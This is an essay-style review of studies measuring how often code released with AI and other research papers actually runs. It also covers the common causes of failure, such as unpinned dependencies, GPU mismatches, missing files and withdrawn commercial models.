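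Authors can fairly ask for a competent tester who follows their instructions, uses the operating system they name and looks up error messages before giving up. They can also ask to see the log of a failure before anyone publishes it. The Arizona team did something like this for the second version of its survey, and might have avoided many of the worst complaints about the first version by doing it from the start. Authors can't reasonably ask testers to wait for months or to accept a new version of the code.

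Readers need a rate that doesn't depend on the authors' help, because the person who wrote the code is usually a student, who will graduate and forget the details. Professors forget too, as Regehr noted. The best single figure is probably the share of programs that a competent outsider can get working in about a day without help. A second figure, for the same programs after one question to the authors and a fixed wait of perhaps two weeks, would show how much their help adds. In the Arizona study, only the 48.3% figure comes close to the first, and nothing corresponds to the second.

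Testers should also record how long they spent on each program and how skilled they are, so that others can work out the success rate for a different time limit. The Brown organisers' form has a space for the minutes spent and three skill levels, from someone who knows little beyond the standard build command to someone who can build the Linux kernel. With such records, a study could report what share of programs worked after ten minutes, an hour or a day, instead of using a single limit.

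Collberg and Proebsting proposed that every paper carry a "sharing contract" stating what its authors will make available, for how long, and how much technical support they will give, so that reviewers could take the promise into account. The sample contract they wrote for their own study offered free help with installation and free bug fixes until the end of 2016. Even some of their critics, including Gaudet, liked the idea of such statements. Collberg and Proebsting also wanted funding agencies to pay for staff who document code and help other groups run it.

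## How often released research code runs

People who have tried by hand to run the code of AI papers report success with 25% to 88% of the releases they tested. The 25% comes from eight papers on language processing and the 88% from 24 safety benchmarks, so neither is a good guide to AI research as a whole. Other researchers cite a figure of about 44%, from the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues. That study tested code from papers at security conferences and did not ask their authors for help, so it does not show how much code from AI conferences runs, with or without such help.

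### Machine-learning code from security conferences

Olszewski and colleagues at the University of Florida went through the papers that four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security) published from 2013 to 2022. They kept papers that discussed machine learning, trained a model and reported a new score for it. Two people screened each year's papers, and the group included every paper that either of them picked, 744 in total. Typical papers use machine learning to detect malicious PDF files or guess passwords.

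To find the code, the group looked for a link in the paper, searched the web for the title and checked the authors' websites. They found one link only in a Twitter thread. In total they found 298 releases, covering 40% of the papers.

A tester copied each release to the group's servers and followed the README. If the README had no instructions, the tester tried any file that looked like the main program. Testers spent at most an hour setting up and debugging each release. If they had to train a model first, they stopped after ten hours, even if the authors recommended longer, because some models would have needed months. A second person reviewed each result and could suggest a workaround for code that had failed, and the group recorded the better outcome. The project took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

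The group wrote to authors when it needed permission to download something, and some of those requests went unanswered for months. It does not report asking them for help when code failed.

Of the releases, 28% worked straight away. With an hour of work per release, testers raised this to 44% by installing missing packages, changing file paths or fixing errors. Code ran for about 18% of all 744 papers.

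Some later papers give the share of releases that run as 46%. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), which used the 2023 data to test an automated checker, is one of them. The difference probably comes from a small inconsistency in the original paper. Its text gives 56% failures and 44% successes, but its counts for the four conferences add up to 166 failures and 136 successes. That makes 302 releases instead of 298, because the counts for each conference exceed that conference's total by one. Dividing 136 by 298 gives 46%, while subtracting the 166 failures from 298 leaves 132, or 44%. The group also gives 42% where it adds up rounded categories. The best figure to quote is 44%, which the group used in 2025, though it differs from the 46% figure by only four programs.

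The group's lenient definition of running matters much more. Of the 136 successes, 59 gave the published results and 11 gave different ones. The other 66 executed but lacked arguments, files or outputs. If running requires output, only the first 70, or 23% of the releases, certainly qualify. Some of the 66 probably do too, so the rate by that definition is between 23% and 44% (or 46%).

The group's 2025 study covered four other security conferences, with almost the same time limits. Most of the papers did not involve machine learning, but 324 did, and 115 of those came with code. Olszewski and colleagues got 39% of these releases to run with few or no edits, and lacked the hardware for another 5%. Excluding those 5% would raise the rate to about 41%, so the two studies agree quite closely.

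### The effect of artifact evaluation

Some conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test the code of accepted papers and award badges to code that works. USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences in the 2023 study to introduce it, in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before and after that year and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). They concluded that the committees had yet to achieve their goals. That conclusion is too strong, because the test used yearly shares with only three years of data after the change and could easily miss a real improvement.

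They also noticed that code submitted to the USENIX committee worked more often than other code, but they had too few cases for a proper test. Their 2025 study had more cases, including papers from ACSAC and WiSec, two conferences that had offered artifact evaluation since 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated code was an estimated 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run. At WiSec, the estimate ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so evaluation may have made no difference there.

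The gap may come from how the two conferences evaluate code, though the WiSec sample was small. WiSec's volunteers try the code and tell the authors the outcome. At ACSAC, volunteers and authors discuss the code for a month, and authors can fix whatever fails and resubmit it before anyone else downloads it.

Submission is voluntary, though, and authors whose code works are more likely to submit it, which probably explains some of the benefit at ACSAC. Across both conferences, Olszewski and colleagues could run 15% of the releases that authors had not submitted, 53% of those with a "functional" badge and 64% of those with a "reproduced" badge, although only 22 releases had a "reproduced" badge.

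More than a third of the releases with a functional badge did not run, although volunteers had once judged them to work. In the 2023 study, the group followed the instructions for 19 machine-learning papers that USENIX had evaluated in 2022 and agreed with the badges of 15. For the other four, the volunteers had often had access to data that the public did not, or outside packages had changed since. A badge is good evidence that code once ran for somebody, but weaker evidence that it runs now.

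### Safety benchmarks

The highest rate comes from code meant for other people to use. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied papers that introduce safety tests for large language models. The tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads; jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules; and hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. The team looked for every such paper from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found 31.

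Of the 31 papers, 27 had a public repository, but three of those contained only data. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run the example scripts in the other 24. They had a server with four powerful GPUs and up to four hours per release for set-up and debugging. The team kept the better of the two outcomes for each release. Together they spent more than 220 hours on the study.

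Chu and colleagues got 21 of the 24 releases (88%) to run, 12 of them with no changes beyond what the instructions described. They mostly report these results as shares of all 31 papers, which gives 68% for code that runs and 39% for code that runs unmodified. They also describe the 39% as a share of repositories and say the remaining 61% need modifications. But by their own counts, that 61% includes only nine releases that ran after modifications. The rest are three releases that never ran and seven papers with no code to run.

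The 88% figure is unusually favourable for several reasons. The code was at most a few years old, the testers had four times as long as in the security studies, and they ran example scripts instead of whole experiments. The successful scripts took an average of two hours to debug and execute, so many would probably have failed under a one-hour limit. Benchmark authors also have a stronger reason than most to make their code work, because a benchmark that nobody else can run is of little use.

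Releasing code that runs may help a paper get cited. Chu and colleagues found that papers with runnable code collected citations significantly faster than papers without accessible code (p = 0.004). Compared with the same group, the difference was also significant for papers whose code ran unmodified (p = 0.005), but not for those whose code needed changes. Only three releases were broken, so the study could not show that working code attracts more citations than broken code.

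The authors' fame is another possible explanation for the difference. The citation rate rose with the h-index (a measure of past citations) of a paper's most-cited author, with a correlation of 0.71. Famous authors did not write tidier code, as judged by programs that check code for style and errors, and tidier code did not get more citations. Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers reward code that works, even if it is badly written. That is plausible, but correlations in 31 papers can't establish it.

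### Tests in which the authors could help

Two studies come close to testing the full claim that less than half of AI code runs even with the authors' help. In both, testers ran released code and wrote to the authors when it failed.

In the smaller study, *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics* (2022), Arvan, Pina and Parde randomly chose eight of the 723 papers that linked to code at EMNLP 2021, a large conference on language processing. They gave each paper the same limited amount of time and computing, but do not specify how much. They counted an attempt as successful if it gave any results at all.

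Two of the eight releases that Arvan and colleagues tested worked without trouble, which is the 25% that others quote. The instructions for one of those two called for 200 passes through the training data, but the team had the resources for only one pass. The other six releases failed for reasons that included a missing explanation of which file to run and a download that no longer existed.

After fixing what they could, Arvan and colleagues contacted the authors about six papers. For five, they posted a question on the repository's GitHub page four or five months before the deadline for their own final version, and emailed the first author 45 days before the deadline. For the sixth, they sent only the email. Four of the six groups never answered, and one replied but had not found a solution by the deadline. The last sent a fix that other users said worked, but it came too late for the team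 to test. If it did work, the rate rises to three out of eight, or 38%.

If 2 of 8 randomly chosen releases run, the share that runs across the whole conference could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Arvan and colleagues add that some failures may reflect their own lack of expertise, since random selection gave them papers on unfamiliar topics. They also mention a similarly small but more encouraging test by Wieling and colleagues (2018). Wieling's team used the released code and data of ten papers from ACL, another language-processing conference, and got close to the published results for six.

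The larger test concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or films to show a customer. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) tested whether new methods that use neural networks were better than older, simpler ones. A fair comparison required the original code. They searched by hand through six conferences from 2015 to 2018, including KDD (data mining), IJCAI and RecSys (recommender systems), and selected all 26 papers that proposed a neural method for ranking items from the past behaviour of many users.

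A paper passed if the team could use the authors' own code to set up its experiment with reasonable effort. The code had to include the model, the training procedure and a way to compute recommendations. Some authors had published only a skeleton with major parts missing, which did not count. At least one of the paper's datasets had to be public. If the authors had not shared their split of the data into training and test sets, the paper had to describe it well enough for the team to recreate it.

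When the code was missing or did not run, the team emailed all the paper's authors and waited 30 days. If nobody gave a positive answer, it treated the code as unavailable. It also asked authors for help when it had problems with the data or could not reproduce the published results. None of the other tests here used author help as thoroughly.

Twelve of the 26 papers (46%) passed. The team ran all 12 methods in a common framework, leaving the core of each unchanged, and compared them with older methods. The pass rate ranged from one of seven papers at RecSys to five of seven at IJCAI and three of four at KDD. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), an earlier version of the work, covered 18 papers, of which seven (39%) passed. For that version, the team accepted code that worked as it was or with minimal changes.

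Even with the authors' help, 46% of the papers in this sample had working code, but the 14 failures include papers whose authors never provided any code. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues do not report how many papers had no code. Most AI papers from those years had no public code, so there may well have been at least three in this sample. In that case, at most 23 papers had released code, and the code worked for 12 of them, which is over half.

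### Does less than half of AI code run?

Testers who spent about an hour per program, without help, could run 39% to 44% of the code releases from ordinary machine-learning papers at security conferences. Other samples of AI releases are too small to add much evidence.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials where they existed. The team dropped eight because it could not get the data or hardware. Among the other 22, it fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared both code and data (six of seven), compared with 33% of those that shared only data. Code must run to reproduce even part of a published result, so the code for these well-known papers usually ran. Code from a typical paper would probably run less often, because it has fewer users to report bugs and sometimes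 fix them.

There is much less evidence for the "even with author help" part. It rests on the recommender study, which supports it only for papers, and on Arvan and colleagues' eight releases. Perhaps an email fixed one of the six EMNLP failures. If one in six failures in the 2023 security study had been fixed the same way, its 44% would have risen to about 54%. One fix is far too little evidence for a forecast, but 44% is too close to half to assume that author help would not have pushed it past 50%.

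None of these teams tested a random sample of releases from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or the large computer-vision conferences, where most of the best-known AI research appears. The rate there could be higher, because researchers at those conferences write machine-learning code professionally and many of them expect others to build on it. It could also be lower, because their experiments tend to need more computing power than an outsider has. The evidence so far suggests that, in one area of AI research, a bit under half of releases run in about an hour without help, and that is a reasonable guess for the rest.

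### Other fields

The closest comparison comes from software engineering, whose researchers study programming and might be expected to write good code. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) collected all 1,372 research-track papers published from 2015 to 2024 at ICSE, the field's leading conference. Of these, 796 (58%) had released a package that contained something to run. The researchers randomly sampled 100 of the 796, taking more from years that had more packages.

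The first author, who had 12 years of experience as a developer, spent about 500 hours on the 100 packages. The second author, with 15 years of experience, spent another 150 on those that had failed. They had seven machines, including Windows, Linux and Mac computers, and recreated an old operating system when a package needed one. If no software versions were stated, they picked versions from two years before publication, to allow for the time between experiment and paper. They normally gave up after four hours of troubleshooting. They do not mention writing to the packages' authors.

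Forty packages ran completely, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run. Of the 40 that ran completely, 13 needed no changes. Eleven took less than two hours in total, 18 took between two and eight hours, and 11 took longer. If the sample is representative, code ran for about 23% of the ICSE papers (40% of 58%), slightly more than the 18% for machine-learning papers at the big security conferences.

Tests in other fields have mostly been automated because they covered so many files. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) automatically ran more than 9,000 files written in R, a programming language for statistics, that researchers had deposited in Harvard Dataverse, an archive for research data. Of these, 74% crashed, and 56% still crashed after a program corrected some common errors. Pimentel and colleagues (2019) automatically ran Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix code with text and results,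 and about 24% finished without an error. The notebooks came from across GitHub, so they include a lot of code unrelated to research.

These automated rates are hard to compare with the others. Unlike a program, a person can read a README, guess that one file needs the output of another, and often get past an error. But a single R script is much simpler than a typical AI release.

The following table sets out the tests with enough detail to compare. The rates are shares of releases unless it states otherwise.

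| Test | Sample | Papers from | Effort per release | Authors' help | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 298 machine-learning releases, security conferences | 2013–2022 | 1 hour, plus up to 10 hours of training | Access only | The code executes | 44% |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 115 machine-learning releases, other security conferences | 2013–2023 | As above | Access only | The code runs with at most small edits | 39% |
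| Chu and colleagues | 24 releases of safety benchmarks | 2022–2024 | Up to 4 hours | Access only | Example scripts run | 88% |
| Arvan and colleagues | 8 language-processing releases | 2021 | Fixed but not stated | Questions by GitHub and email | The code gives any results | 25% |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 26 papers on recommender systems | 2015–2018 | "Reasonable effort" | Emails to all authors, 30-day wait | Working code and usable data | 46% of papers |
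| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 software-engineering releases | 2015–2024 | About 4 hours of troubleshooting | None reported | The whole package runs | 40% |
| Trisovic and colleagues | Over 9,000 R files, many fields | 2010–2020 | Automatic | None | The file finishes without an error | 26%, or 44% after cleaning |

### Is AI code worse?

Machine-learning code probably doesn't fail more often than other research code. The fairest comparison is within the 2025 security study, because the same people tested all the code under the same limits. Olszewski and colleagues got 39% of the machine-learning releases to run, compared with 38% for hardware security, 33% for both mobile and systems security, 29% for network security and 21% for cryptography. The order of the topics isn't very reliable, because the group used a program to sort many of the papers and some fit more than one topic, but machine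 learning clearly did no worse than the others.

They suggest this is because a machine-learning program normally has to calculate a score to test its model, and that score is the paper's result. For a new network protocol that is supposed to be faster, researchers have to write a separate script to measure its speed, and they may not publish it. This explains why machine-learning results are easier to reproduce, but it is a weaker explanation for why the code would run more often.

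Machine-learning code also ran more often than software engineering code under similar time limits. Of the 100 ICSE packages, 13 ran unchanged and another six ran after less than an hour of fixes. The published categories don't account for six other successful packages, so between 19 and 25 would have passed a test that allowed an hour of repairs. Testers with a one-hour limit got 44% of the machine-learning releases from security conferences to run. Some of this gap comes from definitions. Muttakin and colleagues required the whole package to run and put 24 others in a separate "partial" category, some of which would have counted as running in the 2023 security study.

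In most fields where somebody has checked, about half or more of the released code fails on a first serious attempt to run it, and AI is no exception.

### Age, time and skill

All of these studies tested code after publication, sometimes long after, and code that ran when it was released can stop working later. At ICSE, none of the four sampled packages from 2015 and 2016 ran. The 2025 security study's figures imply that, among papers with any code, the code ran for roughly 25% of those from 2019 and 42% of those from 2023. Low rates for older papers therefore partly reflect their age, and the 2023 study included code up to ten years old.

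Age doesn't fully explain why research code fails, because newer code sometimes did worse. Muttakin and colleagues got 8 of 11 packages from 2021 to run, but only 10 of 20 from 2023 and 7 of 22 from 2024. The yearly numbers are small, so this may be chance, but research code doesn't seem to simply decay at a steady rate. To separate age from quality, somebody would have to test releases when they appear and again years later. The comparison of USENIX badges with later attempts comes closest to this, but it covers only 19 papers.

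Two of the teams had a second person repeat the work, which makes it easier to judge how much the tester's skill matters. The second ICSE tester tried all 37 packages that the first had failed to run and got one of them to run in part. The junior and senior researchers who tested the safety benchmarks appear to have agreed on 22 of 24 releases. So when testers are competent and have a few hours, a second tester rarely changes the result. The Arizona students' first verdicts, made in half an hour, were much less stable.

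Agreement between two testers on the same team is limited evidence, since both may lack the same knowledge. The ICSE testers had decades of programming experience between them but had not worked on most of the topics they tested. A specialist who already uses similar code, and knows which old library version it needs, would probably have gotten a few more programs to run. Most readers who download a paper's code have less experience and patience than these testers, so their success rate is likely to be lower than the published rates.

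## Why the code fails to run

Outsiders first have to install the software that the code depends on, and most attempts run into trouble there. Muttakin and colleagues found problems with the environment in 55 of the 60 software-engineering packages that ran only in part or not at all. Later steps can fail because of missing files, wrong commands or data that is no longer available to download.

### Missing and unpinned dependencies

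A Python program loads each library with a line such as "import numpy" and stops at that line if the library is not installed. Authors rarely notice that their list of required libraries is incomplete, because over months of work they have installed everything the code needs. An outsider who starts with an empty machine gets an error for each library missing from the list.

Often, a repository has no list of the software its code needs. Blum and Schenkel (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility*, examined the 151,759 GitHub repositories that were still online out of those linked to about 200,000 computer-science publications in the Papers with Code index. Only 70,741 (46.6%) had any file that could help to rebuild the environment, such as a requirements.txt, the equivalent file for Conda (another installer) or a recipe for a container. About 13% of the repositories contained no Python code,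 the only language studied, so the share among Python repositories may be as high as 54%. Notebooks seem to be worse. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks did not document their outside dependencies.

Many of the lists leave out versions. Of the 82,225 requirements files that Blum and Schenkel collected, 43% gave a version for every package, 32% for some and 18% for none. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, was the most common entry, and 30% of its entries had no version. Yet 98.5% of the entries for certifi, a bundle of security certificates that expire, had one. Few people would add certifi by hand, so many of the fully pinned files probably came from a command that records every package installed on the author's machine. Authors who typed the list themselves probably included only the main libraries.

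Installation can fail even when the code comes with a list of package versions, because those versions may conflict. If one package needs a NumPy older than 1.24 and another needs a newer one, no installation can satisfy both. *ReproScore* (2026) compared 423 repositories by how they had failed. Those that failed during installation described their environments best, but listed conflicting versions. Those that crashed because of a missing library or missing data mostly had no list. Conflicts can take a long time to resolve, and Muttakin and colleagues needed nearly ten hours for one package with circular dependencies.

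### One failure, step by step

Suppose a researcher writes an evaluation script in early 2021 with NumPy 1.19 installed. The script stores its scores in an array and uses np.float to set the number type. The requirements file lists "numpy" without a version. The script runs, and the researcher publishes the code with the paper.

In NumPy, np.float was only another name for float, Python's ordinary type for decimal numbers. In a message to NumPy's mailing list, *Deprecating python type aliases (np.int, np.long, np.str, ...)*, Berg (2020) called the name confusing because C uses "float" for a less precise type. Berg announced a plan to retire it and several similar names, and expected many projects to have to update their code.

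NumPy 1.20, released on 30 January 2021, still contained np.float and similar names but discouraged people from using them. NumPy 1.24, released on 18 December 2022, removed np.float and other names, according to its release notes. Developers had almost two years to change their code, but a researcher who had moved on to the next paper had no reason to check it.

In 2023 an outsider copies the repository and installs the dependencies with pip, Python's standard installer. Because the dependency file doesn't specify a NumPy version, pip installs the newest one that supports the outsider's version of Python. For Python 3.8, that is NumPy 1.24. The installation and the line "import numpy" both succeed, but the program crashes when it reaches the line with np.float, with the error "module 'numpy' has no attribute 'float'". If the script trains a model before evaluating it, the crash may come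 after hours of computing.

Somebody with Python 3.7 would have had no trouble, because the last NumPy version to support it, 1.21, still has the name. Two people can therefore follow the same instructions correctly on the same day and get opposite results.

The fix given in the error message is to replace np.float with float, which does not change what the program does. This takes a minute in the researcher's own code but is harder when np.float appears inside another library, as in the bug report *Error with numpy >= 1.24 (numpy.float removed)*. The outsider then has to edit that library, wait for a new version of it, or install an older NumPy that another package may not accept.

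The line "numpy==1.19.5" would have prevented the crash, but only for people with a Python version from the same period. Under a much newer Python, pip finds no prebuilt copy of NumPy 1.19.5 and tries to build one from source code, which often fails. So Blum and Schenkel consider an entry adequate only if it gives both the NumPy version and the Python version. A requirements file can't install a different Python, so authors have to state the Python version in the README or use a tool like Conda.

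### How small risks add up

A change like this is unlikely in any one library, but research code loads many. Those libraries have their own dependencies, most of which authors may not know about. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, had AI agents write 300 small software projects. The projects typically declared 3 packages but loaded 37 on average. Although these projects were not code released with papers, a typical deep-learning program also loads dozens of packages.

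Suppose that a program has 40 dependencies and that each has a 2% chance of having changed in a way that breaks the program. The chance that all 40 still work is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

If a program uses 40 libraries and each independently has a 2% chance of breaking it, the program has a 45% chance of running. That chance is 67% if the risk per library is 1%, and 13% if it is 5%. At a 2% risk, pinning the versions of 3 libraries and leaving the other 37 open raises the chance only from 45% to 47%. A complete record of the environment therefore helps much more than a short list of the main libraries.

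Nobody has measured the 2%, and the calculation assumes that libraries break independently. One change can break many libraries at once, as happened when NumPy removed np.float, and this makes the chance that everything works higher than 45%. But the calculation also leaves out clashes between libraries that work separately, which lower the chance. 40 libraries form 780 pairs that might clash.

Older releases need repairs more often. In *DeployBench*, Wang and colleagues had to fix incompatibilities with modern software in 5 of 10 releases from 2011 to 2018, compared with 3 of 41 newer ones. One of the older releases, a 2011 data storage system called SILT, used special number types that TBB, a library for parallel programs, has since dropped. An AI agent got SILT to build by changing eight files and adding a 52-line file that imitates the old types. Few people who only want to try a program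 would do that much work.

Releases also tend to have several kinds of problem at once. Wang and colleagues had five AI models try to set up all 51 releases, and none of the models succeeded on 19 of them. Those 19 had an average of 3.5 kinds of problem, compared with 2.6 for the releases that some models set up and others did not.

### Graphics chips and drivers

AI code also has to match the graphics chip (GPU) it runs on. A requirements file can specify the versions of PyTorch and CUDA, but it cannot install the GPU's driver, which is part of the operating system. Many research projects also include custom GPU routines, which each user has to compile to match their own hardware and software.

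In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang and colleagues describe a failed setup of Sapiens, a repository from Meta's research group that uses the computer vision library mmcv. Two AI agents each installed more than 11 gigabytes of software. PyTorch could then detect the GPU and the program could load mmcv, but training stopped immediately because the copy of mmcv lacked its compiled GPU part. The agents needed a copy that matched their versions of PyTorch and CUDA, and instructions rarely mention that step.

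The same pattern held across all 44 repositories. Depending on the agent, PyTorch detected the GPU in 80% to 93% of the environments, but computation on a single GPU worked in only 42% to 49%. Newer agents would probably score higher, but detecting a GPU would still not show that the code can use it.

Several programs crashed because they lacked the packages wandb or TensorBoard, which only record and display training progress. Others mixed frameworks, so a project written mainly in PyTorch also needed JAX or TensorFlow for one step.

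### Missing files and private paths

Even when the environment works, code can fail because the public copy is missing files or changes. Researchers edit a copy on their own computers and choose when to upload changes to GitHub. Muttakin and colleagues quote a user of one software-engineering package who found that it didn't work as published and guessed that the authors had made changes without uploading them.

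Authors sometimes leave files out of a repository by accident. Over half of the repositories in Blum and Schenkel's survey have a .gitignore file, which lists the kinds of file that Git, the system behind GitHub, should not upload. An author who excludes all tables to keep out a huge dataset may also exclude a small table that the code needs. Git doesn't store empty folders either, so a folder that the author made by hand to hold results will be missing from other people's copies. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists both kinds of failure. One study's package lacked a table named Coding Stories 2.csv, and another stopped because it had no "outputs" folder.

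File paths can also make code crash. A script may read its data from a location such as /home/anna/project/data, which exists only on Anna's computer. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), which tested notebooks from biomedical papers, attributes 24% of the failures inside its containers to notebooks that could not find a file, often because of such a path.

Even a dependency list can contain private paths. Blum and Schenkel found 1,696 requirements files (2%) that install a package from a folder on the author's own machine. Authors may do this without noticing, because if Conda installed a package, the usual command for exporting the list can record the folder it came from instead of its version number.

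A wrong path is easy to correct if the user has the file and knows where the code expects it. Muttakin and colleagues fixed such problems by rearranging folders in 16 of the 100 packages they studied and editing configuration files in 6. If the file exists only on the author's computer, the user has to recreate it or ask the author for it.

### Undocumented settings

The command in the README may also be missing an option. Authors write the README after running their experiments many times with options that they remember or keep in private notes, so they can easily forget to include one that they always use.

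Muttakin and colleagues had to change the instructions for 31 of the 100 packages. In one case they spent five hours on a division-by-zero error that occurred because the instructions started a container without the option that gives it access to the GPU. The program presumably counted zero GPUs and tried to divide its work among them. Another command specified the number of GPUs on the authors' machine, and the testers had to change it to match their own.

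*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who asked whether a README's test command was wrong. The README had one command for testing the model on simulated data and another for real data, but the second looked like a copy of the first and didn't work on real measurements. Running that command once would have revealed the mistake.

### Data, checkpoints and withdrawn models

Authors often keep their datasets and checkpoints on a university server or a personal cloud account. The links stop working when the account closes, the server moves or the storage company changes its rules. In *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, Zhang (2019) tried five of the most popular AI repositories of 2018. One of them, Learning-to-See-in-the-Dark, had well-written instructions, but Google Drive's policies blocked the download of its data. The link worked again a few days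 later. Zhang adds that Google changes how programs access Drive every few years, which breaks older download scripts.

Of the software-engineering packages that lacked data, scripts or configuration files, Muttakin and colleagues got only 15% to run. They succeeded either because the packages' creators had also supplied a container with the missing parts, or because they could rebuild the files from other clues.

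Code that relies on a company's AI model can stop working even if the authors release everything they have. In many studies of language models, researchers send questions to a commercial model over the internet and analyse its answers. In January 2024, OpenAI switched off text-davinci-003, which many researchers had used in their experiments, and scripts that request it now get an error. Substituting a newer model will probably make the code run, but the experiment then tests a different model. The authors can't prevent this because they never had a copy of the model to share, but they can publish the answers they received so that others can rerun the analysis.

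### Hardware and paid software

Some code fails only because the outsider's computer has too little memory. A model that fits on the GPUs used for the paper may not fit on an ordinary one, and the program then crashes. Other code needs a particular kind of computer. For example, one of the software-engineering packages needed a Mac to process its data.

Paid software can also keep code from running. Three packages in the social-science test needed Stata, a commercial statistics program that the test machine did not have. Five of the 51 releases in *DeployBench* require the user to compile a modified Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and start it in a simulated computer. Cheap cloud machines have made this easier, but it is still a lot of work for a reader who wants to check one table.

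### How common each cause is

The most detailed count of causes comes from the ICSE packages. The table covers the 60 packages that ran only in part or not at all, most of which had more than one problem.

| Problem | Packages out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Any problem with the environment | 55 |
| No description of the operating system or hardware | 47 |
| No list of required libraries or tools | 33 |
| No version numbers for the language or libraries | 30 |
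| Any problem with the documentation | 42 |
| Unclear or badly ordered steps | 24 |
| Missing steps | 19 |

Many of the packages that ran had some of these problems too, so the table does not show which problem stopped each package. Of the packages with none of the three specific environment problems in the table, 79% ran, compared with 35% of those with one and 8% of those with all three. Careful authors probably also write better code, so describing the environment better would not by itself raise the success rate that much.

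AI agents that set up software projects run into similar problems. Of the failures that *HerAgent* (2026) classified, 46% involved missing dependencies, 18% conflicts between dependencies, 6% missing system tools and 5% the wrong version of a language or build tool. The remaining 26% were mostly mistakes in the agents' own scripts or tests.

Complaints from users give a different picture. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected them from GitHub, where anybody can report a problem with a repository by opening an "issue". They started with the 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, and used a language model to pick out the issues about reproducing the paper. This left 7,553 problems in 1,149 papers, which they sorted into four categories:

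| Category | What happens | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate crash | The program fails at the start | Missing libraries, broken imports |
| Late crash | It fails during training or evaluation | Too little memory, data of the wrong shape |
| Silent wrong set-up | The release does not match the paper, even if its scripts run | Wrong configuration, missing checkpoint, unexplained data preparation |
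| Silent wrong number | It finishes, but the result differs from the published one | Often impossible to tell without running the code |

Silent wrong set-ups were the largest category at every conference, making up 52% to 59% of the problems. Most complaints were therefore not about crashes, and many of these programs would count as running. But the category also includes missing checkpoints and missing evaluation commands, which can prevent an outsider from getting any result.

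The difference from the ICSE study probably has a lot to do with who recorded the problems. Testers record every obstacle, whereas users install a missing library themselves and write to the authors only about problems they can't fix. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users fix some problems without reporting them and may report only the first one they meet.

Their sample also favours popular code, because people don't report problems with code they haven't tried. Only 9% of the accepted papers had both a reported problem and a usable repository, and a few heavily used repositories supplied many of the reports. The most popular repositories are missing, however, because Li and colleagues left out any with more than 100 issues, which would have taken too many requests to download. The 7,553 problems in 1,149 papers therefore don't give a failure rate for AI research.

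Code can have problems that no user has reported. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to read three repositories with no reported issues. It listed 18 problems, and their manual check supported 14 of them. They also looked at 89 papers that had a single user complaint and where the agent's top finding was a different problem. All 89 findings had concrete evidence. Instructions that didn't match the repository accounted for 27 of them, gaps in the dependencies for 23, missing or poorly described materials for 23, missing evaluation steps for 13, and differences between the paper's method and the code for 3.

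### Why authors release untested code

Most of these mistakes would show up if researchers followed their own instructions on a clean machine before publishing, but few seem to do so. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) checked 3,474 repositories linked in papers from the 2024 editions of ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS for signs of good engineering practice. About 90% contained Python code.

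At ICML, 95% of the repositories had a README, but only about half had a licence that allows others to reuse the code. At most 39% had a file listing the code's dependencies in either of the two usual formats. About a quarter were packaged, so that one command can install the code and everything it needs. Automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works, were rare at all three conferences. ICLR did slightly better than the others on most of these measures.

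Wolter and Veeramacheneni searched only the top folder of each repository, so they missed some files, which lowered their 39% figure. They also followed every GitHub link in a paper, which raised it, because some links led to other people's well-known tools, and these tend to be in better shape than the paper's own code. The 39% is believable because it is fairly close to Blum and Schenkel's 47%, which also counts packaging and container files.

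Code fails to run partly because research groups face deadlines and compete to publish first. Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that a group saves time by skipping tests, packaging and lists of dependencies. Neural networks are also difficult to test because training takes a long time, results vary from run to run, and often nobody knows in advance what the correct output is. Wolter and Veeramacheneni warn that strict demands could lead authors to withhold their code, and suggest tidying it up between acceptance and the conference.

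Lack of time explains the missing tests better than the missing dependency lists, since pip and Conda can each write a complete list with a single command. More likely, researchers leave out the list because they never see the code fail. It works on the only machine where they run it, and nobody asks them to try another.

Research code is also usually written only to fill in the tables of one paper. Zhang's survey of 1,798 AI repositories found that 44% had fewer than ten commits (saved sets of changes), which suggests that many authors uploaded the finished code and left it. Only 20% had changed in the previous 90 days. Zhang suspected that many authors lose interest after publication. The Arizona team found that the student who wrote the program had often graduated, so some authors could no longer help.

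Researchers get little reward for maintaining old code. A paper counts on a CV as soon as a conference accepts it, and three years of answering users' questions adds nothing. Papers with working code are cited more, but the extra citations come late, and it isn't clear that the code is the reason. Of the 7,553 problems Li and colleagues collected, 43% were still open at the time. They could find a clear code change that solved the problem for only 150 of the closed ones, though authors may have settled many others with a written answer.

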